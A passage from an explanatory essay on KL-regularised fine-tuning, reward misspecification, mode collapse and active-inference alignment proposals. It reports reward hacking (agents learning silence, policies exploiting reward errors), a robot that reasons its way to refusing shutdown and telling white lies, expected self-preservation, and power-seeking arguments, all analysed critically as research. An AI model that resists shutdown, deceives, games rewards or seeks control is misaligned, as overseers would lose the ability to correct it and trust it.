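Hubinger and colleagues also count *mode collapse* as evidence against the hypothesis. Fine-tuned models often give much less varied responses than their originals, which Hubinger and colleagues would not expect of models close to the posterior. Later work has weakened this evidence by showing that the posterior can itself be highly concentrated. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends the Bayesian account to learning from examples in a prompt, which it models as inferring the task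 from the examples. The mathematics supports calling the *target* of fine-tuning a conditional distribution, but whether the trained network works like a predictor is an empirical question about its internal workings and its behaviour in new situations.

### Does the penalty protect against wrong rewards?

In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models on a proxy reward while tracking a second reward that stood in for the true one. As the models diverged from the original model, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Hubinger and colleagues point out that adding an explicit KL penalty produced more proxy reward at a given divergence but no more true reward. In those experiments, stopping training early protected the true reward just as well.

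In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when the penalty can fail completely. (Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it.) They treat the reward as the response's true worth plus an error, and the answer depends on how rare very large errors are. Suppose that under the original model, the chance of an error above t is either 1/t³ (*heavy-tailed*) or exp(−t) (*light-tailed*). The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by about 10 points by making huge errors more frequent.

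| Change to the model | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|
| Errors above 1,000 occur 1% of the time | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Errors above 1,000,000 occur once in 100,000 responses | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the model can gain arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty by producing ever larger errors ever more rarely. It otherwise behaves like the original model, so its responses are worth no more than before. With such errors, Z is infinite for every β, so the posterior does not exist. Limiting the length of responses makes Z finite, but it can still be enormous. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true worth, and true worth has no upper limit, the average true worth of the responses grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

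Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that one of the models, Starling 7B, scored unusually highly. Producing the highest-scoring of these texts 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Catastrophic failure of this kind therefore seems unlikely for those reward models. But errors are probably not independent of true worth. If only mediocre responses have scoring errors, selecting for extreme scores yields mostly mediocre responses, even when the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a dependence like this explains the decline that Gao's team saw.

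Conditioning directly on a high score leads to similar failures, so replacing reinforcement learning with exact sampling would not solve the problem. Bounding the reward helps more. In the three-response example, capping rewards at 1 gives the third response a probability of only 0.018 at β = 1. But a cap also hides real differences in reward, as it would for a trading program whose profits and losses can be very large.

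Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, find a weakness in the prior instead. The original model only imitates people. In an unfamiliar situation, its training data don't settle what they would do, so it must give some probability to actions they would never take. An agent trained for reward can learn to take those actions. Making an event of probability p certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the original model, which is 4.6 nats for the third response in the example and 10 nats for an event with a chance of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something simple and unprecedented has happened, a policy can earn nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from an idealised Bayesian imitator. This holds however safely the imitated people behaved, and more training data barely helps.

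Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher, the original model played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Each agent's total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, so the agents learned to say nothing and let the student fall silent too. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few empty turns the original model also gave more silence a high probability. Another language model rated the original teacher above the trained one in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20. The experiment had only a handful of runs and an obviously poor reward, but it shows how a small divergence can lead to very different behaviour. The researchers advise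 developers to monitor the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token.

The proposed remedy is a more cautious prior. Suppose two equally plausible models of a person assign probabilities of 0.02 and 0 to an action. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages them to 0.01, which an agent can exploit. A *pessimistic* imitator uses the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives, here 0, so the penalty for taking the action is infinite. Because these lowest values usually sum to less than 1, the agent uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. If one of the plausible models is correct, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent close to the person. Nobody yet has a practical way to build a pessimistic imitator for large language models.

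### Why responses lose their variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, examined the target distribution directly. Dividing the posterior probability of one response by that of another removes Z:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(x_1)}{\pi^*(x_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(x_1)}{\pi_0(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}$$

In the three-response example, the third response overtakes the first when β falls below 6/ln 70 = 1.41. Developers often use much smaller values. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. The optimum gives every response some probability, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty therefore prevents collapse, but a response with a chance of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

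If two responses have the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, whatever the value of β. It therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, it ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model favoured. The formula does not fully explain this result, because it predicts unchanged odds rather than total collapse. It is even less able to explain any run that settled on the less common answer, so something must also go wrong in the optimisation.

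Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, offers an explanation for the case where rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As β falls towards zero, the target approaches the original model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative frequencies unchanged. A designer can choose β from the desired success rate. If the original model is right 10% of the time, β = 0.147 gives a target that is right 99% of the time. But a real network cannot match the target exactly, and when β is small the objective gives correctness much more weight than variety. Dymetman compares two imperfect models on a problem with three correct answers. One is right 93% of the time and keeps the answers' original proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. When β is below about 0.064, the second model has the higher objective.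 This fits the common finding that training reasoning models makes their first attempt more accurate but can reduce the share of problems they solve at least once in many attempts.

Dymetman suggests training towards the restricted model with the KL divergence in the other order, which penalises a network for leaving out correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards of responses that score above a threshold, so that the target gives them all the same probability. With this method, *mode anchored reward augmentation*, many runs of the 1-or-2 task produced both numbers about equally often. The method also improved scores on a test of creative answers and found more high-scoring molecules in a drug-design task.

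*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected reward itself and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare successes count for more. If the algorithm holds that divisor fixed during each update, training makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. A penalty can then serve just to keep the model near the original.

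Both changes assume that the rewards are right. Suppose the scoring error in the three-response example were smaller, so that the second and third responses both had a reward of 1. The ordinary posterior at β = 1 would give the bad third response a probability of 0.018, because the original model rarely gave it. Mode anchoring with a threshold of 1 would raise this to 0.35, the same as the second response. With the original rewards of 0, 1 and 6, matching probabilities to rewards would give the third response a probability of 6/7, or 0.86. A low prior probability makes an unusual response less likely whether it is good or has been given too high a reward by mistake, so a method that removes this effect needs more reliable rewards.

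### Reasoning models and the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used KL regularisation. That no longer describes research on reasoning models, which are trained on problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model from 2025, was trained with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The standard form of GRPO includes the KL penalty, as in the October 2026 tutorial by Zeng and colleagues. But Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that argue for dropping the penalty because it holds back long chains of reasoning.

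Later papers differ on whether to include the penalty. *ReLaX* (2025) and *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) state their objectives as expected reward alone. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) keep the penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also uses it, to train models without known answers. The reward there comes from agreement among the model's own answers, which the model could achieve by abandoning real reasoning. The penalty discourages this, and its effect grows with the length of the reasoning.

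When a program checks the answers, leaving out the penalty seems to do little harm to accuracy. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) found only small differences between training with and without it. GRPO without the penalty raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems from 41.5% to 54.0%. Checkable rewards remove one source of error, and *ReLaX* argues that they avoid the reward hacking seen with learned preferences. But incorrect code can pass weak tests, and bad reasoning can lead to a right final answer. Accuracy on mathematics problems also shows little about whether a model has kept its other abilities or the variety of its outputs.

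Dropping the penalty removes the prior from the objective. Any distribution over correct answers is then equally good, and which one training reaches depends on where it started, its step size and when it stopped. Hubinger and colleagues regard early stopping and small steps as implicit forms of KL regularisation, but they do not think the exact result of Korbak and colleagues carries over. For a reasoning model trained this way, Bayesian updating is at most an analogy, and the case for treating the model as a conditioned predictor loses its main mathematical support.

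## Proposals for aligned agents based on active inference

People can't simply read off the beliefs and goals of a fine-tuned network. Some proponents of active inference want to build agents that people can inspect, with beliefs and goals stored in separate, labelled parts, like the likelihoods, transitions and preferences in the caregiver's model. They also expect the drive for information to make such an agent ask before it acts, and they want it to serve people by inferring those people's models of the world, including their preferences.

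*AXIOM* (2025) gives some evidence that inspection can work. AXIOM is a game-playing agent from the company VERSES that represents the screen as a few coloured objects and learns how each type moves. In a game where the player has to hit a ball, the researchers could plot where the agent expected to lose points, which was at the bottom of the screen. When they changed the objects' colours halfway through training, the agent treated them as new types and its performance dipped. The researchers could see why, and making the agent identify objects by shape alone restored its performance. But they had built the idea of an object into the agent, and every object in the games was a simple shape in one colour.

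*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its claim about asking with an assistant that asks clarifying questions before starting on a request. The drive for information does not guarantee that an agent will ask first. Suppose a user is equally likely to want a file archived or deleted. Asking has an information gain of ln 2, but so does deleting the file and watching the user's reaction. An agent that asks first does so because it foresees that a wrong deletion would go against its preferences. A reward maximiser unsure what the user wanted would ask for the same reason.

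### Well-being as evidence for a person's model

Da Costa and colleagues define a person's well-being at time t as the log evidence for the person's own generative model P, given the data d that the person has at that time:

$$\text{well-being}(t)=\ln P(d_t)=-\text{harm}(t)$$

Being aligned with someone then means conforming to their model, so that what happens is what the model makes probable. Since an active inference agent's preferences are part of its model, an assistant that learned a person's model would also learn what the person wants. The authors call the definition fairly established in their field and cite work in which it reproduced the behaviour of biological collectives under harm. That work gives some support for the definition as a description of organisms, but little evidence about whether a life that scores well by it is a good one.

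Suppose someone with chronic pain expects to be in pain tomorrow with probability 0.9. A day with pain scores ln 0.9 = −0.11 and a day without it scores ln 0.1 = −2.30, so relief counts as harm. Proponents can reply that P should represent the person's preferences, not their forecasts. This deals with the example, but well-being is then a utility function written as a log probability, as in the dark-room debate. The assistant also has to distinguish the person's preferences from their forecasts, and it may not be able to do so from behaviour alone.

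Another problem is that the assistant can raise the score by changing what the person wants. Suppose someone has a preference of 0.9 for a visitor each day, and nobody comes. Each day scores −2.30. Arranging visits would raise this to −0.11, but so would persuading the person to prefer solitude just as strongly. A designer could rule out persuasion by always using the model the person had before the assistant arrived, but then the assistant would also ignore any genuine change of mind.

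The score also depends on how finely a person divides up the world. Someone equally happy with any of a hundred dinners scores −4.61 every evening, while someone who likes only two dinners scores −0.69. When observations come from a fixed list, one more observation can never raise the total, so an assistant could reduce "harm" by keeping observations from people. Da Costa and colleagues say that the level of detail in the assistant's model of the person must be chosen carefully, and they propose using model evidence for this too. They also point out that a rock at rest conforms to a person's model without helping the person.

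### A sketch of Asimov's First Law

The First Law in Isaac Asimov's robot stories forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Da Costa and colleagues use it as an illustration and do not regard the laws as a practical solution. Their robot has preferences about only one variable, the person's harm h, and chooses the action a with the lowest expected free energy:

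$$G(a)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(h\mid a)\,\|\,p_C(h)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q(h\mid a)}\big[H\big(p(o\mid h)\big)\big]$$

The first term compares the harm the robot predicts with a preferred distribution that favours low harm, for example one that falls off exponentially. The second makes the robot find out how the person is doing. With several people, the robot could apply the same preferences to each independently, though the authors leave the right choice to ethics and society.

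They describe the first term as a source of caution because it penalises outcomes that are improbable under the preferences, but it also penalises causing harm less often than the preferred distribution does. Suppose the preferred distribution assigns probabilities of 90.1% to no harm, 9.0% to mild harm and 0.9% to severe harm, so that each level is ten times less probable than the one below it. A robot that can guarantee no harm, and can observe the person's condition, scores −ln 0.901 = 0.104. If it lets harm happen at exactly the preferred frequencies, it scores 0, which is better. It therefore prefers a plan that severely harms the person about one time in 111. This is the matching problem described earlier, and it disappears if the robot maximises the average log preference instead.

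Da Costa and colleagues expect the robot to learn versions of Asimov's other two laws, which tell robots to obey people and to protect themselves. It would learn to obey because disobedience surprises people and so counts as harm, and to protect itself because it cannot prevent harm if it no longer exists. But they acknowledge that the robot would disobey a person's explicit orders when that makes the person better off, and that a benevolent robot might deceive people, for example by telling white lies.

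An order to shut down puts obedience and self-protection in conflict. Suppose the owner expects the robot to obey with probability 0.99. Refusing then surprises the owner by ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, more than obeying would, and this surprise counts as harm. If the robot predicts that its help will spare the owner 0.1 nats of harm a day, the benefit of staying on outweighs the harm of refusing after 46 days, so a robot that plans a year ahead refuses. Once the owner has learned to expect refusals, the next one surprises them less and counts as less harmful. The proposal includes limiting what such robots can do until the robots understand well enough what benefits people. That is sensible, but someone outside the robot would have to set the limit, because it does not follow from the formula.

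The authors also warn that an agent that models people well can use the model to manipulate them, and that a robot that adopts a person's planning horizon may fail to protect them from dangers they cannot foresee. Building any of this would require agents that can learn the structure of someone else's model. Nobody has yet developed such agents, and the authors say that putting the laws into practice beyond toy examples is a long way off.

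### Concern for a partner in the prisoner's dilemma

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, built a much simpler agent that separates predicting a partner from caring about the partner. Two agents play the prisoner's dilemma for 100 rounds. In each round, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent scores its actions by

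$$G_{\text{social}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{self}}+\lambda\,G_{\text{other}}$$

where the two terms are the expected payoffs of the agent and its partner with the signs reversed, and λ is the agent's concern for the partner. Some agents also learn about the partner. They keep a set of guesses about how cooperative, reciprocal, consistent and concerned the partner is, reweight the guesses after every move, and value actions that reveal the partner's λ.

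For an agent that looks one round ahead and expects the partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperating is better than defecting by

$$5\lambda-q-1$$

λ must therefore be above 0.4 for the agent to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate, but only above 0.2 if the partner is certain to defect. The threshold is lower for a defector because the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, whereas with a cooperator the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 3.

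The main comparison used three types of agent, with 25 runs for each pairing. Two selfish agents (λ = 0) that did not learn about each other defected in every round. Two selfish agents that did learn about each other both defected in 96% of rounds and effectively never both cooperated. Two agents that learned and had a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

When both agents had the same λ, the share of rounds in which both cooperated rose steeply:

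| Concern λ | Learning about the partner | Not learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

For agents that don't learn, Albarracin and colleagues calculate that the rise is steepest at λ = 0.451. They call the effect of learning modest because it raised cooperation by at most 5.8 percentage points when the partner's λ was fixed at 0.7, but learning has a much larger effect in the table.

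The agent that cared about its partner's payoff did very badly when the partner was selfish. With a λ of 0.6, it kept cooperating while either selfish type defected, and it earned 4.99 points less per round than its partner. In a separate test against a program that always defects, it predicted the defections almost perfectly but still earned nothing, while the program earned 5 points per round. It kept cooperating because, under the formula, cooperating is better by 2 − q at λ = 0.6, which is positive whatever the partner does.

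The formula also limits what the main comparison can prove. At λ = 0, cooperating is worse than defecting by 1 + q, so a selfish agent that plans only one step ahead would defect whatever it predicted its partner would do. Planning two steps ahead can change that choice. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, cooperating and then defecting earns 8 points over two rounds if tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, while defecting twice earns 6. A selfish agent with a good model and a two-step horizon would therefore cooperate first. Albarracin and colleagues did not run this test at λ = 0, but at λ = 0.3 a second step of planning raised cooperation with tit-for-tat from 47.0% to 94.7%. When two agents with a λ of 0.4 played each other and one of them planned three steps ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 52.9% to 46.1%, because cooperating now did little to win cooperation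 later.

They also report that the level of concern needed for cooperation depends on the partner's λ and on how the two values vary together, but this finding needs more careful interpretation. With a partner at λ = 0.7 and no learning, one experiment found 72.7% mutual cooperation at λ = 0.25, and another found only 11.7% at λ = 0.3. At the paper's precision of 4, the formula gives almost exactly these figures if the agent expected defection in the first experiment and cooperation in the second. The difference may therefore come from the non-learning agent's initial forecast.

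The authors suggest letting λ fall when a partner does not return the concern, but they have not implemented this. It would protect an agent from being exploited by other agents, but an assistant that cared less about people who treated it badly would be a worse assistant. They also say that any agent with separate parts for prediction and concern should behave in the same way. Their program chooses actions using the payoffs and not the preference distribution, so the experiment supports designing concern explicitly, whether or not the design uses active inference.

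### Gatekeepers for autonomous vehicles

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes leaving the agent unchanged and adding a *gatekeeper*, a program that simulates what the agent is about to do and intervenes when the risk is too high. The gatekeeper's preferences are hidden from the agent, which should make them harder to game.

They tested this on a simulated highway with twelve background vehicles and twelve that started with an aggressive driving style. Gatekeepers supervised either four or all twelve of the aggressive drivers. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible ten-step futures and averaged its risk estimate with those of its neighbours. It switched its vehicle to defensive driving when the risk rose above a threshold, and back when the risk fell. The researchers ran each arrangement 1,200 times for up to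 80 steps and measured crashes and a loss that combined speed, spacing and collisions.

With all twelve drivers supervised, the average loss fell below that of either fixed driving style, with the largest gap around step 25. Crashes were about as frequent as under constant defensive driving for the first half of the run, then became more frequent. With four drivers supervised, there were slightly fewer crashes than with none. Constant defensive driving remained the safest; with gatekeepers, driving was faster but less safe.

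The experiment does not test expected free energy. Because the gatekeepers could see the whole road, Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms, which left the ordinary expected loss, with later steps discounted, as the measure of risk. The drivers were also fixed programs that could not have tried to game a gatekeeper. The results support simulating an agent's next moves and intervening, at least when the simulator is accurate. For safety-critical uses, Walters and colleagues recommend a free energy that penalises information gain, because this discourages unexpected behaviour, so proponents disagree about whether curiosity makes an agent safer.

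### Beliefs and preferences in plain language

Wen (2025), a supporter of the approach, argues in *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* that in complex environments the matrices of a standard active inference agent are hard to read, and the agent's preferences are no more transparent than the weights of a neural network. In August 2025, Wen proposed replacing the numbers with sentences. A language model would write hypotheses about what it observes, what its actions do and what it should prefer. It would also judge free energy in words. Each type of free energy has two equivalent formulas, and the model would reason through both until the conclusions agreed.

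Many such agents would form a hierarchy with human values at the top. Agents would pass preferences down as instructions and errors up as reports. A failure lower down could not spread without approval from above. An agent that ran out of good plans would create specialised successors.

Wen has not built or tested the system, but proposes testing it on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, with added scores for how an agent responds to correction, whether its preferences drift and how readable its reasoning is. The central difficulty is that the sentences may not describe what the language model is doing. Agreement between two formulas cannot show that they do, because the same model interprets both and its description of itself can be wrong in both. Wen acknowledges that research on the internal workings of language models challenges the assumption that natural language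 makes them transparent.

Wen also argues that the drive to minimise surprise makes agents responsive to correction. But the same drive could lead an agent to avoid correction, since an unexpected correction is itself a surprise.

### Shared models instead of shared goals

Roman Leventov, who debated the free energy principle with Steven Byrnes, has argued that people and AI systems should align their models of the world before they align their goals. In his view, if both start from the same facts and use the same principles of science, rationality and ethics, they should arrive at the same predictions and plans, and will then agree on goals without separate effort.

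A reader objected that this fails in zero-sum games. Two chess players may agree about everything on the board and still want opposite results. Leventov could answer that in active inference a model includes preferences, so the players do not share a whole model. But that makes the claim true by definition, because sharing a model would then include sharing goals. Even identical preferences can conflict when each person wants something for themselves, such as the last ticket. Albarracin and colleagues' two selfish agents had the same payoffs, the same knowledge of the game and a way of learning about each other, yet they almost always defected.

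A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Many disagreements about plans do come from disagreements about facts, and an AI system with the right goals can still do harm if it is wrong about the world. Da Costa and colleagues also discuss groups whose members settle into behaviour that suits them all without modelling one another, as gut bacteria do with their host. In simulations, populations reached such an equilibrium when every member had the same model and preferences, though perhaps only over evolutionary time.

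### Language models as active inference agents

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) applies active inference to existing language models. Training a model to predict text resembles perception, since both improve a generative model by reducing prediction error. The model's outputs are its actions, and they change the world when people post them online, carry out plans they contain, feed them into other software or pick up ideas from them.

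Unlike an animal, a language model hardly perceives what its actions do. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Kulveit contrasts this with moving a hand, which immediately changes what one sees. A language model's outputs affect its training data only when developers train a new version, if at all. Kulveit and colleagues expect this feedback loop to tighten as developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, then on conversations with users, and eventually on a continuous stream of both. They predict that models will become more aware of themselves and develop a drive to make the world fit their predictions, even if nobody intends it.

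The account of today's models is helpful in explaining, for example, why they make things up. Their training text jumps between real and fictional settings with no fixed point of view, so they can't distinguish the true world from many false ones. The predicted drive is less certain. Ordinary pre-training adjusts a model to fit existing text and doesn't reward it for making later text easier to predict. For a drive to appear, training would also have to favour models according to how their outputs affected later data. Even without such a drive, feedback can make predictions come true, as when people copy a phrase that a model uses often and the next model learns that the phrase is common. Reinforcement learning does train models on the results of their own actions, but it favours reward rather than predictability.

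### Would such agents seek control?

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals may all pursue things like resources and power, because these are useful for almost any goal. Leventov has equated it with minimising expected free energy over a long future, since an agent can predict its surroundings better if it controls them. Leventov also worries that an AI system might come to see itself as a free energy minimiser and prioritise minimising free energy over the preferences people gave it. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit said that an active inference system without preferences would explore a little and otherwise try to make its environment more predictable.

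This depends on which free energy the agent minimises. If it prefers all observations equally, the first term of its expected free energy is constant, so only the information gain distinguishes its plans and it seeks information. Once it has nothing left to learn, it has no reason to prefer a quiet world to a busy one. It could still be dangerous, because access to laboratories, computers and private conversations would give it information. Da Costa and colleagues say that their agents would be naturally curious about other agents.

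An agent with preferences has an incentive to take control, as a reward maximiser does, though the incentive can be weaker. Suppose an agent gives outcome A a preference of 0.9 and outcome B 0.1, and can see clearly which has occurred. A happens 60% of the time if the agent leaves people alone and 99% of the time if it takes control. Taking control raises the average log preference by 0.86, which is what a reward maximiser would gain. It lowers the expected free energy by only 0.24, because the agent tries to match its preferences and 99% is above the 90% it prefers.

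Researchers dispute how far such arguments predict real behaviour. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges the argument that many agents would pursue power because it would help them reach their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but concludes that this idea may predict little, because it is often impossible to tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The idea predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. So for most active inference agents, whether they seek power depends a lot on the preferences their designers specify.

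Supporters do not claim that active inference removes the problem. Da Costa and colleagues' robot may learn to protect itself, and Wen expects agents to start trying to preserve themselves, bargain for resources and build reputations. Wen would require agents to state such aims in plain language and keep records that people can audit, but these safeguards work only if the statements are honest.

### The size of the demonstrations

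AXIOM is among the largest published tests of active inference as a way of building agents. The agent learned ten simple games from the screen image in 10,000 steps each, and the paper compares it with two efficient reinforcement learning agents, BBF and DreamerV3. The table shows the average total reward over ten runs for five of the games.

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | BBF | DreamerV3 |
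|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |

AXIOM had a higher average than BBF and DreamerV3 in six games and tied for the best in two. The paper says AXIOM did at least as well as both in every game, but its averages on Cross and Drive were lower than theirs. AXIOM used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

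This is a real advantage in learning from little data, but it probably comes from the built-in knowledge of objects. The agent's average score was higher without the information-gain term in eight of the ten games, though often by less than the variation between runs. The term led the agent to places that were informative but lowered its score.

The researchers left Atari games and Minecraft to future work. VERSES's *Active Inference Research* lists a later system that controls robots in Habitat, Meta's simulated home environment, and reports that it outperformed other systems there without pre-training. Rearranging objects in a house is harder than playing AXIOM's games, but it is still a narrow problem.

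The frontier models of 2026 are far larger than AXIOM. Even the "small" language models in the toxicity experiments described earlier had at least 80 times as many parameters. Frontier models also write software and answer questions in most fields of knowledge, and AXIOM's games test no comparable abilities. People can read AXIOM's model of a few moving shapes, but this gives little reason to expect that they could read the model of an agent able to do such work.
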